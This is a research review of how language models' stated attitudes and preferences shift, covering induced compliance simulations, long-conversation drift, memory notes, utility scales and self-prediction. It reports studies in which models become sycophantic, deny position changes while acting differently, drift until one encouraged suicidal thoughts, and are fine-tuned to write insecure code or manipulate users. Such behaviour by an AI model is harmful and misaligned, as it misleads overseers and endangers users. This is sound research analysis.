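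The researchers made many adjustments by hand, changing each simulation and testing it again until the expected result appeared. In early runs, the agents weren't bored by the peg task because they treated it as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. The agents also helped the experimenter out of kindness, whatever the payment, until the researchers repeatedly stressed how small or large it was. In the product simulation, they worried about surveillance and criticised capitalism. In the worm simulation, some objected to the ethics of the study and others thought of insects as a source of protein.

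Because Matyas and colleagues tuned the simulations until they matched the classic results, the match is weak evidence for any of the theories. They claim only that each process, as they built it, can produce the results in suitable circumstances. But that is enough to weaken arguments that infer mechanism from behaviour. Agents that search for contradictions and an agent that never does gave the same answer to the question Festinger and Carlsmith asked. If a model of unknown design gives that answer too, we cannot tell from the answer which of these processes it used, or whether it used a different one.

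The same caution applies to the plain model's failures. Matyas and colleagues take them as a sign that the classic effects came from the added steps rather than anything already in Gemma 2. The failures are evidence against the idea that any model trained on human text will automatically reproduce textbook dissonance. But Gemma 2 is much smaller than the leading models, it was playing characters described in the third person, and nobody asked it to write an essay with or without a choice. Its failures therefore may not cast much doubt on the GPT-4o result.

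Behaviour can still distinguish between theories that predict different things. Matyas and colleagues had some agents write about a personal value before the experiment, which in people can reduce later attitude change. In the Aronson agent, the exercise reduced attitude change whether or not the value was related to the task, because it protected the character's view of itself. In the Festinger and Bem agents, it did so only when the value gave the character a reason for what it was about to do, such as helpfulness before agreeing to a favour. But the exercise at first increased attitude change, and the researchers had to adjust the simulations again before it worked as intended.

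## How stated views move over long conversations

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved after it wrote a single essay. In a long conversation a model writes many replies, and if it infers its views from them, their influence should grow as they accumulate. But the model also reads a lot of text it did not write, and most experiments on long conversations don't separate the effects of the two.

### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

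In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them one of four long tasks, and then asked the question again with the task still in the context window. In the debate task, two models that disagreed about a moral dilemma, or about whether to answer a possibly unsafe request, argued for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing and summarised it. In the research task, a model searched the web for political writing and wrote a report.

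The researchers measured stated belief by making the model choose between two opposing positions. They also gave it tasks in which an action implied a position. For example, a model that supports a ban on single-use plastics might have to choose utensils. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action reflected.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

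| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
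| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Actions changed in every task, but often at a different rate from answers. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answers more often. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that an agent can deny that its position has changed while acting differently. The overall rates don't show how often this happened, because answers and actions may have changed on different questions.

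The percentages also count changes in both directions, so they exaggerate how far a model moved overall. Reading changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers. Yet its share of conservative answers moved by only 2.2 percentage points after conservative texts and 15.2 after progressive ones. Many of its changes must have cancelled out, either because the texts pushed it different ways on different questions or because some answers varied by chance. (The AIhub article opens by saying that Grok 4 was "trained" on conservative philosophy. The text was only in its context window.)

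### What the models read and what they wrote

A model's own words accumulated in all four tasks, but no task isolated their effect. In a debate, the context window fills with the model's arguments and its opponent's. In the reading task, the model read a book and then had to write a summary that would "fully capture the spirit of the document". This is a little like writing an essay on command, so the summary might shift the model's view as GPT-4o's essays did. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove the summary before asking the question again, or present it as someone else's.

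The debates still provide some evidence about whether models infer their beliefs from their own words. Each model was told to argue for its own view, so its early replies should have supported its original answer. If models mainly inferred their beliefs from those replies, debating should have entrenched them. GPT-5 instead changed more than half its answers, so the other model's arguments, or a tendency to agree with them, must have mattered more. But once GPT-5 had conceded a point, that concession was also in its context window and may have made further concessions easier.

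Models can also change their answers after reading a single argument. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports how much models agreed with political statements on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt included an argument against the statement, a DeepSeek model's average score fell from 0.39 to −0.53. An argument in favour left it almost unchanged, at 0.35.

Geng and colleagues used ten political questions to test which parts of a text caused the change. They masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, or showed the model only those sentences. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts mattered more than specific information. The evidence for this is weaker for Grok 4 with conservative texts. Its rate of change was 90% both when 200 sentences were masked and when it saw only those 200. Either part of the text was enough to produce that rate, so we can't tell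 from the experiment which part had the effect when both were present.

Users can shift a model's stated view much as a debating opponent can. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns with simulated users who held a firm view. In 44% of these conversations, the model began with a different position from the user's and ended up sharing it. Most changes started from neutrality, and models moved towards agreeing and disagreeing with the claim under discussion about equally often. The models' neutral first replies can't explain the direction of these shifts, because they favor neither side.

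### Arguing an assigned side

Assigning a side makes a debate more like an induced compliance experiment. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. They ran 60 debates between different models, and 60 in each of several versions where a model debated a copy of itself.

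| Debate | Average confidence after the opening speech | After the rebuttal | After the final speech | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. An observer who gave each side an 83.3% chance would be assigning a total of 166.6%.

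In a single debate, both models could reasonably be confident of winning, because each had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two card players who each see only their own good hand can both reasonably expect to win. Prasad and Nguyen therefore slightly overstate the point when they call high confidence on both sides a logical impossibility. But half of all players in such games lose, so accurate estimates must average 50% across many games. The debaters' final average was 33 points too high.

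Seeing one more speech of its own than of its opponent's might explain why a model started out overconfident, but it doesn't easily explain why its confidence grew. When a model gave its first estimate, it had seen one speech of its own and none of its opponent's. By its last estimate, it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's. Its own speeches now made up three fifths of the debate instead of all of it, but there were more of them arguing that it was right.

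That would fit a model making an inference from its own words, but the model could also be playing the part of a debater, since debaters in ordinary text rarely announce that they are losing. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose by only about 3 points over the debate. Confidence in winning is also different from an attitude towards the motion, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case without believing the client.

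In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) assigned models to support or oppose statements on 20 controversial topics in 20-turn debates. After every turn, each model answered a questionnaire about its stance with the conversation still in its context. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved towards neutrality, whichever side they had argued. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance.

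Under Bem's theory, an assigned role is a good reason to discount what one said, so the theory doesn't predict that models would adopt the side they argued. It doesn't predict movement towards the other side either, and the opponent's arguments can explain that movement more easily. Grok's firmness is hard to interpret because its assigned role remained in the system prompt, so it may have been answering the questionnaire in character.

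### Drift in persona and values

A long conversation can also change the character a model seems to be playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this inside three open models. They recorded each model's average internal activity when it answered as the ordinary Assistant and when it played characters such as a ghost, a hermit or a pirate. The difference between the two averages defines a direction:

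Assistant axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in other roles

A new reply's position along this direction shows how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. The models stayed close to their usual position during coding and other practical tasks, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by keeping the model's activity within its normal range along this direction.

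Coding conversations contain many of the model's own replies but show little drift, so the number of replies cannot be the main cause. The subject and what the user says about it matter more. The model's own words may still reinforce a drift once it has begun, since each unusual reply is evidence that the speaker is not the ordinary Assistant. Researchers could measure how much those replies contribute by replacing them with typical Assistant ones and leaving the user's messages unchanged.

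Values seem to move less in simulated societies, where models play people with assigned values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared each character's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. With Gemma-4-E4B, the model that drifted most, 6.4% of characters changed position by a strict standard and 2.4% by a lenient one. The measure probably understates drift, because the whole history includes the first two conversations. The paper also reports that many characters assigned moderate values ended up more traditional and more concerned with survival than assigned. If they moved little after the first conversations, much of this gap must have been there from the start.

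### Growth, levelling off and reversal

If a model treated each statement it made in favour of a position as new evidence that it holds that position, it should keep moving towards certainty. This should happen even if later statements counted for less, as they do in Bigelow and colleagues' equation.

Few of the measured shifts grow steadily over a conversation. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion task, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Debaters' confidence in winning did grow steadily, by 4.8 points and then 5.6. But when Prasad and Nguyen told models that their probability of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose by 5.8 points and then by only 1.3, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Three rounds are too few to show where confidence would end up in either case.

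Ko and Geiping ran longer conversations, some without assigned sides. When two copies of a model discussed a topic this way, their stance settled at a level typical of that model. On a scale from 1 to 5, Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku stayed slightly below the midpoint of 3. Neither became steadily more extreme, even though each copy was reading its own views and those of a copy likely to share them.

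This counts against a simple feedback loop in which a model's lean in one direction, visible in its earlier words, makes it lean further, but it doesn't rule out inference about the speaker. If the transcript shows a speaker with mild views, more text expressing those views should strengthen the inference that they are mild. A stored preference would also explain why each model returns to its own level. The reversals among GPT models are harder to explain as inference from their own earlier words, unless the models had already begun to concede.

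Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a general account of levelling off. They measured how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a standard for sticking to the user's goal. If D is the difference at one turn, they estimate its average change by the next as

change in D = a + bD

When b is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and D settles at −a/b. With the invented values a = 6 and b = −0.3, D settles at 20. Starting from 0, it rises to 6, then 10.2, then 13.1, in ever smaller steps. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the goal lowered its estimated settling point from 20.4 to 17.6.

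If D merely fluctuated at random around a fixed level, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would still be negative. A negative b therefore does not prove that anything pulls the model back. The effect of the reminders is better evidence that drift can be reduced, but Dongre and colleagues measured adherence to a goal in conversations of about ten turns, and attitudes may not behave the same way.

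### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many agents now save notes or "memories", which software puts into the context window of later conversations. A model can then express the same attitude in chat after chat because the same note is in its context each time, even though its weights have not changed.

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment on how models' stated views move, which Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) credits to Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andy Hall. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. In half the sessions a manager soon accepted the work, and in the rest the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why. Afterwards the models answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

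After the repetitive work, the models expressed less faith in the social system. The average shift was only 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about 0.3 points. The largest standardised effect was 0.6 standard deviations, for Sonnet, but this figure has the same problem as GPT-4o's effect sizes.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, models wrote a short note for "a future instance of yourself", which would be working in a different setting. New sessions then received these notes and did the easy version of the work. On average, models given notes from the repetitive work still expressed less faith in the system. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

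Copying political statements is therefore an unlikely explanation. In the new sessions, the models may have inferred what a worker with such a past would think and answered as that worker. This resembles self-inference, but reading about arbitrary managers might make any reader more critical of the system. Presenting the same notes to models as another agent's would distinguish these two explanations. The researchers call the follow-up preliminary, and some models' writing showed that they suspected a test.

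How a user presents a claim affects whether an agent saves it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested false claims that users persuaded agents to accept. The agent program Hermes saved a claim in 74% of runs when the user framed it as a signed memory, but in only 23% when the user framed it as a personal opinion. Opinions still caused later failures nearly as often as claims about the agent's working environment (40% to 41%, compared with 44% to 48%). Repeating a claim during the first chat hardly affected whether the agent saved it and raised later failures only slightly.

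Notes also tend to omit the context of a statement. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agent programs had stored about earlier proposals. In 27% to 47% of cases, one program kept outdated values after the user had revised them. When a proposal had a limited scope, the other program preserved that limit only 4% to 11% of the time. Some notes made proposals look settled when the user had never accepted them.

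Losing context in saved notes could matter a lot for a model that infers its attitudes as Bem described. If a note records that the assistant praised Putin, but not that the user insisted on it, the model has no reason to discount the praise in a later session. It could reasonably infer an attitude that the original conversation did not support, then express it in replies that also become notes. To find out whether such an attitude is a stored preference, researchers therefore have to delete both the notes and the conversation before they ask again.

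## Preferences that remain when the conversation is removed

If a model gives the same opinion in many fresh contexts, its earlier replies cannot be the reason, because the conversations share only the model's weights and the wording of the question. Researchers looking for stored preferences therefore ask many questions, each in its own context, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other and stay the same when the questions are reworded.

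### Turning choices into a scale

In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They described two outcomes, A and B, in each request and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

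A model may choose differently from one attempt to the next, so the researchers used a random-utility model. It treats the value of each outcome as a number that varies around an average. If outcome x has average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the variation follows a bell curve, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ converts a gap in value into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

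In an invented example, a model picks the fall in poverty over a pet parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over the kayak 69% of the time. We set every variance to 0.5 so that the denominator is 1, which makes the first gap 1.0 and the second 0.5. Only gaps matter, so we can set the kayak at 0, which puts the parrot at 0.5 and the fall in poverty at 1.5.

| Pair | Gap in utility | Probability of choosing the first |
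|---|---|---|
| Fall in poverty or parrot | 1.0 | 84% (observed) |
| Parrot or kayak | 0.5 | 69% (observed) |
| Fall in poverty or kayak | 1.5 | 93% (predicted) |

The last row tests whether one scale can describe all three choices. It can if the model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak about 93% of the time. If the model usually picks the kayak, its preferences are circular and no scale can describe them. Mazeika and colleagues asked about a sample of the 124,750 pairs in a list of 500 outcomes, fitted the scale, and checked its predictions on pairs they had left out.

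The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. Circular preferences also became rarer, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of sampled triples. Choosing at random between each pair would make about a quarter of triples circular. Larger models also carried their choices over to questions without lettered options, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

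These results are hard to explain if a model makes up each answer independently. A model that had learned which outcomes people usually call good would also produce a consistent ranking, so the results do not require the "value systems" that Mazeika and colleagues describe. But such a ranking would still be in the weights, so it would count as a stored preference.

### Format, order and wording

A stored preference should also stay much the same when the question is asked differently. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, reworded questions and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of A and B. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. They also hardly changed when the question followed long records of software repairs. This test is useful for checking the effect of length, but the records were unrelated to the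 choices, so it provides little evidence about the effect of an earlier essay that argues for one side.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied only whether the answer options were in ascending or descending order, and whether the model replied with a number or the option's words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the surveys.

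Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Making a model give reasons before its rating had a large effect when the letters differed in their attitude to the long and short term (0.77 on the researchers' measure), and almost none when they differed in their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). Some models' preferences also changed with the role given in the prompt (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach). The researchers call the change of role trivial, but applicants and employers could reasonably want different things from a letter.

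The survey result is partly a product of the settings, because Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which can magnify small changes in probability. And 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Still, reversing the options could change which country a model appears to resemble most.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. A correlation doesn't change when every outcome shifts by the same amount. If a new format raised every rating by 0.2, the correlation between the old and new ratings would be 1, but the average would rise by nearly twice Khan and colleagues' benchmark. A model could therefore rank outcomes consistently without having a stable level of agreement with a statement. The ranking is better evidence of stored preferences, but most studies of attitude change in models, including the ones on Putin,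 measure levels of agreement.

### When the model may decline to choose

Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from each pair of the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, as in the original study, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", which is close to Schwarz's view of human attitudes.

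GPT-4o may be almost indifferent between countries, so that forcing it to choose turns a very slight leaning into a visible preference. Or it may have a real leaning and a trained habit of declaring all lives equal whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues seem to favour the second explanation, since they note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. Neither experiment rules out either explanation.

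The trade of ten lives for one seems to require more than a slight leaning, but the method can produce it from one. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of saving N lives from a country with the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where b reflects the country and a reflects how much the number of lives matters. For two countries with the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. Suppose the difference in b is 0.23, an invented figure. If a is 1, the rate is about 1.3 lives for one. If a is 0.1, it is about ten for one. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore appear to value one nationality ten times as highly as another, even though its leaning between them is small.

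The order of the options raises a similar problem. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which one was listed first. When the amount was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant choice of A as an expression of indifference, and they show that the scale fits better when they average over the two orders and treat such cases as ties.

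Averaging is sensible, but a simple bias towards the letter A would produce the same pattern. Suppose the label adds 3 to the log odds of picking A. If the model's preference adds only 0.5 to the log odds of the outcome it prefers, it picks A at least 92% of the time in either order. If the preference adds 6, the model picks the outcome it prefers at least 95% of the time in either order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that an indifferent model with no bias towards a position should give each label half the probability. Under either explanation, the preference between $3,000 and a car is weak and the preference between $10,000 and a car is strong, so order effects roughly indicate how firmly a model holds a preference.

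### Newer models and what their preferences do

Preferences are coherent in newer models too. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scales to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The scales predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9%. Many of the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved, and those choices would have been easy to predict even if a model simply preferred larger numbers. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policy proposals, where a model could not just choose the larger number.

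A further experiment tested whether the preferences affected anything besides further choices. Models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models, which did not see the promised outcome, compared one entry written for each kind of outcome and judged which was better.

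| What differed between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, rather than a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they were able to do better, but promising an outcome they had ranked highly did not improve it, even when that outcome was saving a thousand lives. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model. They did not test the most capable models of the time. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so a promised outcome can sometimes affect it.

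This narrows what "stored preference" can mean. The weights contain a disposition to choose some outcomes over others, but it may show up only when the model has to choose or evaluate. Similarly, a person may say she prefers opera to football but never go to the opera. Bem's theory would predict that her attitude weakens as she observes her own behaviour, but a model in a fresh context has no behaviour to observe.

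### Describing a trained habit

Evidence that a self-report can come from the weights would be stronger if researchers had put the disposition there themselves, as Jan Betley and colleagues did in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples to behave in a certain way. The models could then describe the behaviour, although no training example had described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the set-ups with Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

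In the first, a model learned to choose risky gambles over smaller but certain rewards. In the second, a model learned to write code with security flaws. In the third, a model learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it itself. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in one word. The table shows how often the answers correctly described the trained behaviour.

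| Trained behaviour | Training that changed every layer | Training that made a minimal change to one layer | A fixed push to the model's internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The model cannot be basing these reports on a transcript of its own behaviour, because nothing in the context window shows it choosing a gamble or writing flawed code. Some prompts mention that the model has been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, but not which way. The model also has to answer in one word, so it cannot first produce examples and then draw a conclusion from them. The information must come from the weights, which the training changed.

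But a correct report doesn't have to come from introspection, in which the model detects its own disposition and reports it. Training on risky choices might make words connected with risk more likely in all sorts of answers. That one change would lead the model both to choose the gamble and to say "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the answer depending on the choice.

The last column of the table supports this simpler explanation. Bozoukov and colleagues searched for a single vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity) that would make an ordinary model behave like the trained one. Adding it also produced the self-descriptions about as often as training did. The rest of the model could in principle detect the added vector and report it, but the results can be explained without that. A useful check would be to ask a model trained to take risks what a stranger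 prefers. If it answered "risk" for the stranger too, its answer about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that removing the part they shared hardly affected the reports. They take this as a sign that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" rather than a unified self-awareness. But the vectors would probably differ even if models used the same ability to recognize both dispositions, because gambles and insecure code have little in common.

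### Agreement without a conversation

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) found in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* that models' answers in separate contexts agree more than chance would predict. They used number sequences that could continue in more than one way. For example, the number after 7, 11, 15 is 19 if the rule is to multiply each number's position in the sequence by 4 and add 3, but another rule in their set gives 15 again. They asked for the next number in one context and the rule in another, then checked whether the two answers matched.

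| Model | Answers that matched | Expected if the model picked valid answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

Telling the models to pick randomly when several rules fitted made little difference. The two older models usually overestimated their own consistency, and GPT-4 greatly underestimated its own. A model can therefore behave consistently because of its weights without accurately estimating how consistent it is.

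Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers mostly train a model by scoring one reply at a time, so it can do well on each reply and still contradict itself across them. They list sensitivity to rewording and to the user's apparent beliefs among the failures that persist. They propose scoring sets of related replies together, which would train consistency directly. Such training could give the model a stored preference it didn't have before or strengthen an existing one.

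Bartsch and colleagues also examined the probabilities that text-davinci-003 assigned to different continuations, which they could not do for the other models. They found that the other valid continuations nearly always ranked above every invalid one, and concluded that the model gives significant weight to alternatives. But the median log probability of a valid alternative was about −13.8, which is roughly one in a million if these are natural logarithms, so the typical alternative would almost never have appeared in ordinary sampling. A different context might have made it more likely, but the experiment did not test that.

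### A stored leaning as a starting point

Stored and inferred preferences can coexist, because an inference from context needs a starting point. In Bem's formula, that starting point is the prior odds, and the natural counterpart for a model is its distribution of answers in a fresh context. Earlier turns in the conversation then shift those odds.

As an invented example, suppose that in a fresh context a model chooses $3,000 over a car 60% of the time, and $10,000 over the car 99% of the time. Suppose also that the odds of it taking the money are divided by 6 if the assistant wrote earlier in the conversation that it would rather own things than have cash.

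| Offer | Takes the money in a fresh context | After one such statement | After three, if each counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or the car | 60% (odds 1.5 to 1) | 20% | 1% |
| $10,000 or the car | 99% (odds 99 to 1) | 94% | 31% |

The same statement moves the first answer by 40 points and the second by 5. With greedy decoding, the first answer would flip from the money to the car and the second would not change at all. A researcher who tested only the first question might conclude that the model constructs its preferences from the conversation, and one who tested only the second might conclude that it reads them out of its weights. Yet the last column shows that enough context can overturn a strong leaning too. (It exaggerates how quickly, because later statements usually count for less, as Bigelow and colleagues found with their transcripts of characters.)

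This matches Bem's condition that people infer their attitudes when internal cues are weak, but it does not confirm his theory, because copying could divide the odds by 6 just as inference could. The pattern also depends on a statement having the same effect on the odds whatever their starting point, and Wang and Koch's mixed results with planted moral judgments suggest that this does not always hold.

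How reliably a model repeats a preference is also a risky measure of the preference's strength. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's leadership stayed close to the midpoint of the scale after an unrelated essay but fell almost two points after a critical one. A model may give the midpoint consistently because it has learned to sound neutral about politicians, just as GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time Khan and colleagues offered it. To learn how firmly a model holds a view, researchers also have to measure how much contrary text it takes to change its answer.

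## Whether models know more about themselves than the transcript shows

A model whose weights contain a leaning may or may not be able to report it. As with Bem's observers, if its reports rest only on its visible behaviour, another reader of the same transcript should know just as much about it. Researchers who study language models look for cases where this fails because a model has privileged access, meaning a way of knowing its own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. (The strongest version of Bem's theory denies even this.)

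A fair outside reader is usually a different model. A second copy of the same model processes a transcript in nearly the same way, so it would share most of whatever access the first copy has to itself.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They described a prompt to the model and asked for a property of the answer it would give. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second character of its response, it should answer "u". Other questions were about whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the more profitable option in a business decision. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its prediction against what it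 did in a separate context.

At first, models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new sets of prompts.

| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
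|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Effect of hints or challenges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

In the first two rows, each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data did not remove the advantage either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

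In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, none of which included a prediction. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

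Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the property it was asked about. This would explain why training on a model's behaviour helps that model predict itself more than it helps another model predict it, since the other model has to work out what a different network would do. It would also explain some of the failures. Models could not beat the simple guess when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply, all of which are hard to simulate before producing the first token.

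GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points. Training in self-prediction also brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

The last row of the table matters most for beliefs because it covers how firmly Llama holds a view, such as whether it would switch its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this well, but GPT-4o predicted it just as well after seeing enough of Llama's past behaviour, without access to Llama's weights.

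### Comparing a model with its near twins

A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can merely because the other model works differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by testing 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. If a model has privileged access to itself, its reports should match its own internal preferences better than those of a nearly identical model.

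The researchers measured a preference directly by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated its reported preference from the probabilities of its possible replies. They then correlated each model's reported preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

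Models were good at judging grammar both ways, but their reports correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. A model's reports also didn't match its own preferences detectably better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. After Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models were, the reports matched other models' preferences slightly better than expected, which is the opposite of privileged access. In a second experiment, they asked models which of two words should continue a text and again found no closer match to a model's own preferences, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation.

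Comparisons between near twins were unlikely to show an advantage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's reports correlate 0.20 with its own preferences, and that these preferences correlate 0.95 with its twin's. If the reports depend only on the model's own preferences, they should still correlate 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 with the twin's, and a gap of 0.01 is easy to miss. The comparisons with less similar models are more informative, and they did not show privileged access.

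These results make it risky to treat an untrained model's account of itself as a readout of its internal state. They don't directly contradict the results of Binder and colleagues, whose models needed training before they could predict their own behavior.

### Reading a thermometer

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state causes the description. Their example is a model that writes a sentence and infers from it whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

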